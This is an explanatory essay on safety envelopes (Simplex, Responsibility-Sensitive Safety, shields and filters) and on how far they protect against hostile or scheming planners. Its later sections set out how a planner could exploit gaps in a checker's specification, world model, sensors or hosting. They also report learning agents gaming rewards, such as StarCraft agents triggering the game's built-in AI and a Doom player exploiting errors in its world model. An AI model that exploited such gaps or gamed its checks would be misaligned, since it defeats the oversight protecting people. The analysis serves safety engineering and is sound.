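# Safety envelopes around cooperative planners and around scheming optimizers

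## What a safety envelope does, and how one works on the road

In a safety envelope, a simple, trusted program supervises a complex one and overrides it whenever its next action could lead to harm. Engineers build envelopes around the software that controls self-driving cars, aircraft, spacecraft and robots, mostly because that software has become too complicated for anyone to prove safe on its own. This software doesn't try to get past its supervisor, but an AI system with aims of its own might, and it might also understand the world far better than the program that checks it. Judging how much protection an envelope would still give in that case is harder, and requires knowing how envelopes work around ordinary software.

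### The parts and the cycle

The complex component, the planner, proposes actions. It can be a neural network, a conventional control program or, in some aircraft, a human pilot. A simpler component, the checker, decides whether each proposed action may go ahead. When the checker rejects an action, the backup controller takes over. The backup can be a trusted controller or a fixed safe action, such as braking to a halt.

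The checker relies on two descriptions that people wrote beforehand. The specification formally defines the outcomes the system must never reach, such as two aircraft in formation coming within 30 metres of each other. The world model describes mathematically how actions change the world, such as how quickly a car slows when its brakes engage or how much height an aircraft loses before it pulls out of a dive. If the specification leaves out some harm, or the world model gets the braking rate wrong, the checker cannot detect the mistake.

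The cycle runs many times a second. Sensors measure the current state, and the planner proposes an action. The checker uses the world model to predict where that action would leave the system, and whether the backup controller could still avoid every forbidden outcome from there. If it could, the planner's action passes through unchanged; otherwise, the backup controller's action goes to the brakes or the rudder.

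The checker has to look ahead because a test for harm at the present moment would come too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it has broken no rule, but no action can prevent the crash. The tutorial therefore distinguishes the states that break no rule from the smaller safe set, which consists of the states from which, according to the world model, the backup controller can always avoid the forbidden outcomes.

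For a car driving towards a wall, the boundary of the safe set is the car's stopping distance, which is v²/(2b) metres at speed v and braking rate b. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, that distance is 56.25 metres. The car can still stop in time if it is 60 metres from the wall, but at 50 metres even a perfect planner can't prevent the crash.

Safe sets are harder to find for most other machines, and engineers do it in one of two ways. They can compute the set in advance, which becomes intractable for complicated systems. Or the checker can simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle, which is usually feasible but only as reliable as the forecast, and forecasts become less accurate as they get longer.

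The F-16 fighter has a safety envelope that works by simulation, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the planner in this case, and the system did not have to detect that the pilot was unconscious in order to prevent the crash.

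Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Pilots would have switched off a system that took the controls too readily (one said that a single false alarm would probably be enough). So the designers studied how late pilots chose to pull up, and decided that a rescue is not a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The tutorial likewise recommends that envelopes in general have as large a safe set as is feasible and intervene as rarely as possible. The planner can then operate freely in nearly all of the safe set, up to its edge.

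### Simplex and its relatives

The design goes back to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. An early source is *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995). Simplex combines a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simpler one that engineers can verify, and a decision module that chooses between them. The high-performance controller runs the machine by default. The decision module switches to the simpler controller when the high-performance controller's actions may lead to unsafe behaviour, and switches back once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. Crenshaw (2008), summarizing a later paper by Sha, calls Simplex a way to combine two algorithms so that the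 system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Its designers meant it to guard against malfunction. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) says Simplex keeps the machine under proper control even if the high-performance controller has bugs. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) applies the design to drones, with a decision module that responds to a cyberattack as it would to a fault.

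Later versions relax some of the original requirements. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace the advance proof that the backup controller is safe. In one case study, the architecture provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though the neural networks steering them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

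Engineers in different fields have reinvented the safety envelope many times, so it has many names, from "emergency braking" to "sandboxing". Three of them recur in writing about AI. "Runtime assurance" is the general term for any mechanism that monitors a running system and alters unsafe commands. "Safety filter" describes the same mechanism by its position between the planner and the machine, and it suits the versions that adjust a proposal instead of discarding it. In these versions, the checker solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle to find the action closest to the planner's proposal that keeps the system in the safe set. "Shield" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and usually means an envelope already in place during training.

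A simulation by Hobbs and colleagues shows how switching and filtering differ in practice. The planner constantly commanded full acceleration towards a wall. The switching envelope, Simplex, allowed full acceleration until the car neared the edge of the safe set, then braked with full force. The filter reduced the acceleration gradually and left slightly more room. In both designs, whether the envelope intervenes depends only on the state and the proposed action, not on how the planner chose that action, so a single proof can cover every planner.

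### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

For road traffic, the best-known set of rules that a checker could apply is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They had concluded that test driving could never establish safety. Human driving causes a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and they assumed society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about a billion hours of driving, or thirty billion miles, and the testing would have to start over after every change to the planning software.

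Unsafe systems could also pass such a test. Suppose a car has an accident once in 100 million hours on average, ten times the target rate, and its makers drive it for 100 million hours. By the paper's lemma, the chance that they see no accident is at least 13 per cent (the exact figure is about 37 per cent).

Their alternative was to write down rules and prove things about them. RSS starts from four pieces of common sense. Keep far enough behind the car in front to stop if it brakes abruptly. Leave the cars beside you room to respond, above all when cutting in. Treat right of way as something that others give and you do not take. Be cautious where a parked car might hide a child. (Later presentations add a fifth: if you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.) The paper then turns each of these into mathematics, and the first yields the formula for which RSS is best known, the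 minimum safe distance between two cars in the same lane:

$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_r\,\rho + \frac{a\,\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\,\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right)$$

The symbols stand for the following:

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the present speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- $\rho$ (rho) is the response time, the longest the rear car may take before it starts to brake.
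- $a$ is the greatest acceleration the rear car might apply during that response time.
- $b_{\min}$ is the rate at which the rear car will brake afterwards, at the least.
- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking that one can reasonably expect of the front car.

Two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with a response time of one second, $a$ = 2, $b_{\min}$ = 4 and $b_{\max}$ = 8 metres per second squared. The front car brakes at $b_{\max}$, the hardest the rules allow, and stops after 900/16 = 56.25 metres. The rear car speeds up for the first second, covering 30 + 1 = 31 metres and reaching 32 metres per second. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ and stops after another 1,024/8 = 128 metres. It travels 159 metres in all, so it must start at least 159 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres behind the front car, which is just under three and a half seconds of driving at 30 metres per second.

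The safe distance depends heavily on the parameters. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the logic of the model, Hasuo (2022) uses a response time of 0.3 seconds with the same three rates, which cuts the distance to about 70 metres. If instead a slippery road lowers the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 and nothing else changes, the distance grows to about 145 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the values to regulators, and allowed for different ones on wet or icy roads and for human and robotic drivers.

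The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as anyone can reasonably expect, and that the rear car accelerates for a full response time, which is the worst its own planner can do. It therefore doesn't need to predict what either driver will do. These assumptions make the distances generous. *ScenePilot* (2026), which uses the formula to generate critical test scenarios for self-driving cars, notes that the formula can overestimate the distance needed to avoid a collision in a near miss.

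### The proper response, and blame

A car can fall below the safe distance without doing anything wrong. RSS has a second formula for sideways distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are too short. Two cars can therefore drive side by side in adjacent lanes, as long as there is enough room between them. The last moment before a situation becomes dangerous is called the blame time, and RSS prescribes a "proper response" from that moment on.

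When both cars are travelling in the same direction and keeping to their lane, the proper response requires the rear car to accelerate no faster than $a$ during the response time. After that it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until it has stopped or the distance is safe again. The front car may brake, but no harder than $b_{\max}$. If both cars comply, they cannot collide. If they do collide, the car that departed from its proper response is responsible, and the two can share responsibility if both did.

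Hasuo notes that this fits the Simplex design well, with the distance condition as the checker and the proper response as the backup controller. The planner drives as long as the condition holds. The proper response takes over when the condition is about to fail, and the planner resumes control if the gap opens up again. The planner's complexity no longer hinders the safety proof, because the proof concerns only the checker and the backup controller. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* advertises the same independence from the planner, and promises that a car which applies RSS to any "driving policy" (the company's term for a planner) will never cause an accident.

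RSS defines who is to blame for causing a crash, but it does not promise that there will be no crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car in the middle lane of a busy highway, surrounded by other cars. If a neighbour swerves into it, the car can do nothing to avoid the crash, and a rule against ever being in such a position would mean never leaving the parking lot. Nvidia's competing model, described in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* by Nistér, Lee and colleagues, has the same limit. It guarantees that the car does not contribute to an unsafe situation, whatever others do.

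In the example, the rear car can keep the required distance and still crash without being to blame. Suppose it keeps its 102.75 metres, but the front car has unusually good brakes and slows at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. The front car now stops after 45 metres, 11.25 metres shorter than the formula allowed for. If the rear car speeds up for its whole response time and then brakes at only the required 4, it hits the front car at about 9.5 metres per second, or 34 km/h. RSS assigns responsibility to the front car because $b_{\max}$ is the model's limit on reasonable braking, which a car can physically exceed.

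Mobileye also argued that RSS apportions blame as a person would in each of 37 types of pre-crash situation catalogued by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. These types account for about 99.4 per cent of crashes involving light vehicles. The argument supports RSS as an account of fault, but it does not measure how many crashes the rules prevent, and critics dispute how much the proof establishes.

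RSS is also limited in coverage, because someone has to write and prove a separate rule for each kind of situation (following, cutting in, crossing). Hasuo expects a complete list to take an enormous effort. For situations that no rule covers yet, he advises letting the planner do its best. That is sensible engineering, but it means all the safety in those situations comes from the planner. A gap is a situation in which the envelope permits an action that causes harm, and an incomplete list of rules is one way to get gaps.

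### Where RSS stands now

RSS has entered standards mainly through its assumptions. IEEE 2846, which the engineering association IEEE (2022) published in April of that year, defines a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users may foreseeably behave. Anyone who builds a safety model for automated driving has to consider them. According to Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, RSS was among the research that went into the standard. But an Intel executive involved in the work described the standard as technology neutral, and a company can meet it with a different model. IEEE's working group states that the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios.

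The standard is still active. An amendment, 2846a-2025, adds scenarios with lane changes and more types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal text would follow in the summer. A companion document from April 2025, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing values for the assumptions. Different values could as easily have changed the 102.75 metres in the example to 70 or 145. The eight companies with active votes in the working group include Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, but not Mobileye. IEEE lists no other current projects, though the group invited proposals for new ones at a workshop in July 2026.

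Researchers freely reuse and adapt the formula. *VLM-CASE* (2026) ties its braking term to the road surface, which an AI model identifies from images, and adds distance when visibility is poor. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to driving functions that run outside the vehicle. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) applies the distance rule to air taxis, but warns that it guarantees separation and not a smooth flow of traffic. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a taxonomy of the behaviours that an automated car should demonstrate, includes RSS thresholds as one possible way to fill in the industry's safety-envelope metrics. RSS therefore serves more as a reference point than as a binding rule, and developers use it to build checkers, score test drives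 and argue about fault.

Nearly all the assumptions in these documents concern things outside the planner, such as how hard the car in front can brake, how other drivers behave, and how slippery the road is. They assume very little about the car's own planner, which has been reasonable for driving. A driving planner may run into a missing rule or a bad parameter, but it does not search for one, and it gains nothing from a crash. What changes if a planner does try to get around the rules?

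## Why the safety proof holds for any planner

The proof that an envelope is safe makes no assumptions about the planner, so it applies equally to a planner built to cause a crash and one built to avoid crashes. It does make assumptions about almost everything else, and its usefulness on a real road depends on them.

### The theorem and its proof

Let $x$ be the state of the system and $u$ the action the planner proposes. Let $w$ be a disturbance, which is anything the planner does not control, such as a gust of wind or the braking of the car in front. The world model consists of a function $f$, which gives the state one cycle later as $f(x, u, w)$, and a list of the disturbances to allow for.

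The safe set $S$ contains only states that break no rule, and it has one further property. From every state in $S$, at least one action leads back into $S$ under every disturbance that the model allows. Control theorists call such a set control invariant. The backup controller $b$ is a fixed recipe that picks one such action for each state in $S$. In every cycle, the checker then decides which action the machine carries out:

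$$u_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } f(x,u,w) \in S \text{ for every allowed } w \\ b(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The theorem is that a system which starts in $S$ stays in $S$ for ever, whatever the planner proposes.

The proof is by induction over the cycles. The system starts in $S$ by assumption. Suppose it is still in $S$ after $t$ cycles, and the planner proposes $u$. If $u$ passes the test, the next state is in $S$, because that is what the test checks. If $u$ fails, the backup controller's action replaces it, and the next state is in $S$ because engineers chose $b$ to ensure this. So the system is in $S$ after $t+1$ cycles, and by induction after any number of cycles. Since no state in $S$ breaks a rule, the system never breaks one.

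The argument does not depend on where $u$ came from. The planner can remember everything that has happened, choose at random, change from one cycle to the next, or have a complete copy of the checker's code. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) requires a shield to be safe for every learned controller, including those that base each proposal on the whole history of the system. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives only two conditions for the system to stay safe. The system must start inside the set that the backup controller can maintain, and the filter must reject every action that fails the check.

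In continuous time there is no "next state", so Nagumo's theorem replaces the one-cycle test. At every point on the boundary of $S$, some action must move the system inwards or along the boundary. Real checkers still work in steps, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that testing a predicted path at finitely many points doesn't strictly prove that the path stays safe between them. Engineers therefore use finer steps or add a margin.

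The induction also works without a safe set computed in advance. In one approach that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the system can revert at any time to the most recent backup manoeuvre it has simulated and found safe. The checker allows a new action only if it can find another safe manoeuvre from the state that action leads to. The system therefore keeps a verified way out from one cycle to the next. The Black-Box Simplex design of Mehmood and colleagues also relies on runtime checks, and it requires no information about how the planner or the backup controller works internally.

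### A hostile planner facing a wall

A car is 50 metres from a wall, and its brakes can slow it at 8 metres per second squared. It can stop in time if its speed is at most √(2 × 8 × 50), or about 28 metres per second. Suppose it is travelling at 25 metres per second and its planner is optimizing for a crash. The checker runs ten times a second, and in every cycle the planner requests full acceleration, which is 4 metres per second squared.

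The first demand would leave the car 47.5 metres from the wall and needing 40.3 metres to stop, so the checker allows it. The second would leave 44.9 metres with 41.6 needed, and it also passes. The third would leave 42.3 metres with 42.9 needed, so the checker rejects it and the backup controller brakes. After half a second of braking, the car is slow enough for one more burst of acceleration to pass. The checker then rejects every later demand, and the car stops just under two centimetres from the wall.

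A more extreme demand would only have failed the test sooner. The planner can take the car to the edge of the safe set, which a careful driver would never do, but it can't take the car past that edge.

### Five premises

The theorem is about a model. To protect anyone near a real machine, it needs five premises to be true as well. (It also needs the system to start in the safe set, which engineers can often arrange by starting from rest.)

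1. The specification names the harm. The theorem keeps the system out of the states that somebody listed as forbidden, and only those.
2. The world model is right. Whatever an action really does must be among the effects that the model allows for. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly. In the example above, if the brakes were one per cent weaker than the checker assumes, the same planner would drive the car into the wall at about 6 km/h.
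3. The checker sees the true state. It applies its test to the measured speed and position, so a wrong measurement can produce a wrong verdict.
4. Every action passes through a correctly built checker. In the original Simplex design, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes, safety depends on the checker and the backup controller both running correctly in every cycle. An operating-system fault that crashes either one is enough to lose it.
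5. The backup works and is harmless. The F-16's ground-avoidance system must not respond to a failed navigation unit by rolling upside down and pulling towards the ground. Its designers also stopped it from activating during landings and aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could itself do harm.

None of the proof's five assumptions is about the planner's motives. But the planner may be able to make one of them false if its actions can affect a sensor, a road surface or the computer that runs the checker.

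Engineers have considered for some time that the fourth premise might fail. *S3A* (2012), which extends Simplex from faults to attacks, cites Stuxnet, malware that reprogrammed industrial controllers, as evidence that even a fully trusted controller can be compromised. It describes a version of Simplex in which the checker and the backup controller run on a separate chip from the complex controller, and the checker monitors the computer system as well as the physical machine. This design protects the checker from a planner that tampers with software, but it doesn't prevent harms that the specification leaves out.

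### What a hostile planner can still take away

Even when all five premises hold, a hostile planner can make the machine useless, because the theorem guarantees safety (bad things never happen) but not liveness (good things eventually happen). A planner that always proposes standing still passes every check. If a planner always proposes something dangerous, the backup controller stays in charge, and it may only be able to brake.

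A planner can also do damage between these extremes. A switching envelope is in principle the least restrictive kind, but as Wang and colleagues note, it can produce rapid switching and erratic motion when the planner repeatedly drives the system towards the edge of the safe set. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) gives a simulated example in which such a filter avoids every obstacle, but its commands near them jitter and jump to the control limits. On a real machine this can wear out the actuators and make the ride unpleasant. Filters that adjust proposals instead of replacing them give smoother motion, but they can't ensure that the planner takes the passengers to their destination.

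The loss of usefulness can make the system less safe if it leads people to switch the envelope off. The F-16's designers worried that false alarms would have this effect. A planner that provoked enough justified interventions might have the same effect, and premise 4 would then fail without any tampering.

### The planner as an opponent in a game

Some methods for building envelopes explicitly treat the planner as an adversary. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to generate a shield automatically from a list of rules. They had in mind hardware designs that were too complex to verify or were bought from third parties who do not share the source code. They expected these designs to behave well, but wanted to be certain that the designs would follow a few critical rules.

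The method treats safety as a two-player game. Each turn, one player picks the inputs and the other responds with an output. The second player wins if the system never enters a forbidden state. The winning region, which is the same as the safe set, contains every state from which the second player can win no matter how the first plays.

A computer can find this region by elimination. In the version that Corsi and colleagues use, the algorithm starts with every possible state and removes those that break a rule, along with those in which every available action could lead outside the remaining set under some move by the opponent. Each removal may leave other states without a safe action, so the algorithm repeats the process until there is nothing left to remove. For a machine that moves continuously, they divide the possible states into a grid and let the opponent choose the rounding errors.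 This keeps the proof valid, but the shield may reject some safe actions. For a robot exploring unfamiliar ground, their shield treats everything beyond the range of the sensors as unsafe until the robot has seen it. The shields were safe every time in their experiments, which they call unsurprising because the shields are correct by construction.

In the game that Bloem and colleagues solve, the opponent chooses the planner's outputs as well as the inputs from outside. A shield that wins this game therefore keeps the system safe with any planner, even the worst one.

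Their main example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never both have a green light, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The controller may be very complicated, with sensors, timers and links to other junctions, but the finished shield needs only 41 logic gates and 5 memory elements.

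Correcting a wrong output is easy in this example, but deciding what to do next is harder. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller gives green to the highway too. The shield can keep the highway red or turn both lights red, but it cannot determine which of these the controller should have chosen. It therefore tracks both possibilities until later outputs resolve the ambiguity. The shield is meant to return control as soon as possible, because the original controller may have good qualities that the rules don't cover.

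Bloem and colleagues call a shield k-stabilizing if each correction leads to at most $k$ consecutive steps in which the shield departs from the planner's outputs. This limit holds for any lawful outputs the planner gives next, but it depends on violations being rare. If the planner breaks a rule again during the recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces every rule but no longer tries to stay close to the planner's outputs. In the basic construction, it never leaves this mode. When $k$ is 2 or more, a hostile planner could therefore permanently lose its influence by breaking the rules twice in quick succession, and its other tasks might not get done. Bloem and colleagues also describe a variant that restarts the count after a second violation.

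### A drone that needs its planner's help

For some tasks, no value of $k$ works. Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, found this problem in mission planning for a surveillance drone. A human operator gives high-level orders, and planning software turns them into a series of waypoints. The shield enforces six rules, including that the drone must fly only between directly connected waypoints, leave a restricted zone within two steps and go home when its battery is low.

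The operator orders the drone to watch location 12, which is in the restricted zone. The planner sends it there and tells it to stay. The shield overrides that command to comply with the two-step rule, and sends the drone to location 15. The planner still treats the drone as being at 12, and next commands it to fly to 13. There is no direct route from 15 to 13, so the shield sends the drone to 14 instead. If the operator then wants the drone back at 12, the shield has to deviate again. A single violation can leave the drone's real position different from its assumed position indefinitely, so no k-stabilizing shield exists for this mission.

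Humphrey and colleagues solved this by no longer treating the planner as an opponent during recovery. Their admissible shield guarantees recovery in the fewest possible steps wherever such a guarantee exists. Where none exists, it picks the correction that allows the fastest recovery if the planner helps. For example, if the drone is at 14 but the planner has it recorded at 13, an order to loiter at 13 gives the drone time to catch up. Humphrey and colleagues considered this reasonable because the operator and planner are "not adversarial towards the shield". On the full map of 15 waypoints, their shields could recover in five to seven steps with the planner's help, depending on which rules they enforced. Unlike k-stabilizing shields, they can also handle further violations during recovery and still be able to recover.

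A hostile planner could withhold that help by ordering the drone somewhere new each time it was about to catch up. The drone would still obey the rules but might never complete its mission. The guarantee therefore has two parts. The shield enforces the rules for every planner, while the part about how soon the planner gets control back holds only for planners that cooperate.

### What a perfect filter costs

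The envelope need not hold back a planner that tries to do its job well. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not lower the performance a planner can eventually reach. Many researchers had assumed it would, because a filter interferes with learning and can leave a planner repeatedly running into the filter's limits.

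A perfect filter, in their definition, turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged. It also uses the largest safe set that exists. Write $\phi(s,a)$ for the action that comes out of the filter when the planner proposes $a$ in state $s$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total future reward from taking action $a$ and then acting as well as safety allows. The key step of the proof amounts to this equation:

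$$\max_{\text{all } a} Q(s, \phi(s,a)) = \max_{\text{safe } a} Q(s,a)$$

The two sides are equal because the filter can output every safe action and no unsafe ones. A planner choosing freely behind the filter has the same options as one that follows the safety rules itself. This holds at every step, so the best achievable long-run reward is the same for both. Oh and colleagues also proved that learning is safe throughout, whatever sequence of planners a learning algorithm produces. Algorithms that normally converge on a solution still do so behind the filter, under their usual conditions.

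The experiments used a simulated two-wheeled robot with two tasks. In one it had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls, and in the other it had to follow a circle as fast as possible inside a walled square. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a backup policy, and accepted the action only if the robot could reach a near standstill, which is a safe state for this robot. This filter allowed no violations in any of five training runs on either task. The other filter used a neural network's estimate of which states were safe. Errors in that estimate let some violations through, though fewer than occurred with either of two standard methods without a filter. Final performance with both filters matched or exceeded that of the standard methods.

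The experiments support the theorem, but they also show how hard it is to build a perfect filter. Oh and colleagues say that exact computation of the largest safe set does not scale beyond six continuous dimensions. Their robot's observations had 40 dimensions in one task and 72 in the other, so they used learned backup policies and estimates.

The theorem also describes what a planner can achieve if it learns the task well, but a hostile planner can still do the task badly. "Best safe performance" means the best performance that avoids the listed failures, so if an unlisted harm earns a higher reward, the optimal planner will cause it even behind a perfect filter.

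### Why engineers still want a planner they trust

Hobbs and colleagues write in their tutorial that a properly assured envelope keeps the whole system safe for all time, regardless of the planner. But they warn that runtime assurance should add to confidence in a system's safety and is no substitute for having some confidence in the planner. They also advise against using an envelope where a simple controller would do the job, or where engineers can verify the planner exhaustively. An envelope adds cost, components that can fail and, where cyber security is a concern, attack surface.

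The warning is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem guarantees nothing once a premise fails. If the checker has the wrong braking rate or the specification leaves out a harm, the result depends on what the planner proposes. A planner that drives well will usually still propose something harmless, so people may never notice the gap in the envelope. The engineers rely on this good behaviour as a second layer of protection, which the proof doesn't include.

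The F-16 system shows how much this second layer can matter. Hobbs and colleagues report that test pilots trusted the system more when they knew it was 98 per cent reliable. Suppose this means that it fails to prevent one crash in fifty, and that each failure is independent of the others. That is excellent protection for a pilot who may need it once in a career, but a planner that deliberately dived at the ground fifty times would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting it.

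## Cooperative, indifferent, optimizing and scheming planners

Planners differ greatly in what they propose when a premise of the safety proof fails. They can be distinguished by whether their proposals depend on where these gaps are and, if so, whether they hide this from their overseers, meaning the people and programs that monitor them.

Suppose the checker has the wrong braking rate for wet roads. The first question is whether the planner, after the same training, would drive differently if the error had been in the rate for icy roads instead. Planners fall into four kinds, depending on the answers.

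| Kind | Do its proposals follow the gaps? | Does it hide this? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | No; it stays within the checker's limits | Nothing to hide |
| Indifferent | No; it meets gaps only by chance | Nothing to hide |
| Optimizing | Yes, where a gap raises its score | No |
| Scheming | Yes, where a gap serves its hidden goal | Yes |

Cooperative and indifferent planners give the same answers, but they treat the envelope differently. If engineers tightened the checker's limits, a cooperative planner would adjust, while an indifferent one would carry on as before and the checker would override it more often. The admissible shields of Humphrey and colleagues can hand back control quickly only if the planner is cooperative.

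### A planner that brakes late

A car approaches a wall at 30 metres per second and holds its speed until the checker is about to intervene. At the braking rate of 8 metres per second squared used earlier, that happens 56.25 metres from the wall. But if the brakes are 5 per cent weaker than the world model assumes, the car needs 59.2 metres to stop, and it hits the wall at about 24 km/h. If the planner always started braking at 80 metres, the car would stop in time and the error would go unnoticed.

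The late-braking planner could be optimizing or indifferent, depending on why it brakes late. It may have learned where the checker steps in, and hold its speed until then to save time. Its braking point would then move with the limit, even into a gap, which makes it an optimizing planner although it never looked for a flaw. Or it may never have learned to brake, because the envelope always did the braking. It would then hold its speed wherever the limit was, which makes it indifferent. Either way, the engineers have lost the second layer of protection that a careful planner gives them.

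A planner trained with a safety envelope may never learn to keep itself safe. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, looked for this effect in 880 small neural networks. They varied the type of envelope, the learning algorithm and the penalties, and repeated each combination with ten random seeds. The networks had to keep a pendulum upright or dock a spacecraft by coming within 20 metres of a target at no more than 0.2 metres per second. They then tested the trained planners with the envelope on and off. A planner that succeeded only with the envelope on had come to depend on it.

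These are the success rates for one of the two learning algorithms, with a Simplex envelope that simulated its backup manoeuvre:

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Envelope on | Envelope off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | With or without | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
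| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Under the same conditions, some random seeds produced dependence and others did not. A penalty for each intervention made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. The planners that did best without an envelope had usually trained without one, losing reward whenever they broke a safety rule. These were small networks on simple tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence about modern systems. The mechanism is more general, because a planner earns no extra reward for learning a skill that the envelope already supplies.

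Dependence matters less if the envelope always stays on. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, made that assumption and used the filter to teach a drone's controller. To avoid the jerky motion that a filter can cause, they put the filter into training and reduced the reward $R$ according to the size of each correction:

$$R' = R - \alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{executed}} \rVert^2$$

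The weight $\alpha$ scales the penalty for corrections, which is zero when the filter leaves a proposal unchanged and large when it has to change the proposal a lot. Training with the filter made the controller's flight smoother, improved its final performance, and prevented rule violations during training.

### Robots that learn to work with their filter

Robots can learn to cooperate even without such a penalty. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. Each robot tries to reach the other's end line first, and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

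The researchers first trained a safety filter against a simulated opponent that did its best to make the robot fail. They then trained the robot's planner to win the game with this filter in place. The planner had no description of the filter and received no penalty for corrections. It could learn only from what happened on the field, where the filter's corrections sometimes made it lose.

Wu and colleagues compared their planner, which had trained with the filter, against four planners trained by standard methods to be both safe and successful. They tested those four with and without the same filter added after training. In simulation, the planner that had trained with the filter won 76.5 per cent of its games and avoided violations in 90 per cent. Adding the filter afterwards raised the other planners' safety rates by up to 22.4 percentage points, and some of them then matched it on safety.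 But their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points, and none won more than 54 per cent of its games. According to Wu and colleagues, these planners kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them.

The planner that had trained with the filter was also harder for a deliberate adversary to beat. Its strongest opponent's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 11 percentage points, compared with 54 to 75 points for the strongest opponents of the other planners. The robot also played ten trials in each role against a human. It succeeded in seven trials in each role, and stayed safe in eight as attacker and nine as defender.

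Wu and colleagues describe the planner as having learned to "cooperate with the filter". The comparison supports this, since the same filter helped much less when it was added only after training. But the planner cooperated because overrides made it lose games. If it could win games by exploiting a gap in the filter, the same training could teach it to do so. The filter was itself a learned approximation, and violations still occurred in a tenth of the simulated games. We can't tell from the win and safety rates whether the planner had learned where the filter tends to be wrong.

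### Gaps found by trial and error

Learning systems have often broken constraints that their designers thought were firm. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 cases in which such systems surprised researchers.

Researchers were training teams of agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II, and the rewards kept rising. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents were running out of the area in which they could control their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently. The agents had learned to trigger this takeover because it earned more reward than fighting. A planner in a safety envelope could likewise learn to trigger its backup controller if that controller scored well.

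In another case, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a player entirely inside this world model. The player learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The player had found states in which the world model was wrong, usually because those states were unlike anything in its training data. A checker that relies on a learned world model could make the same kind of error.

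Neither system had a concept of deception, so both count as optimizing planners. But the StarCraft agents stop searching once training ends. If the researchers then moved the boundary, the agents would run to the old place and would need more training to find the new one. The first question therefore has to cover a planner's training as well as its behaviour afterwards. Closing a gap defeats a planner that has stopped learning, but it may find another if it is trained again.

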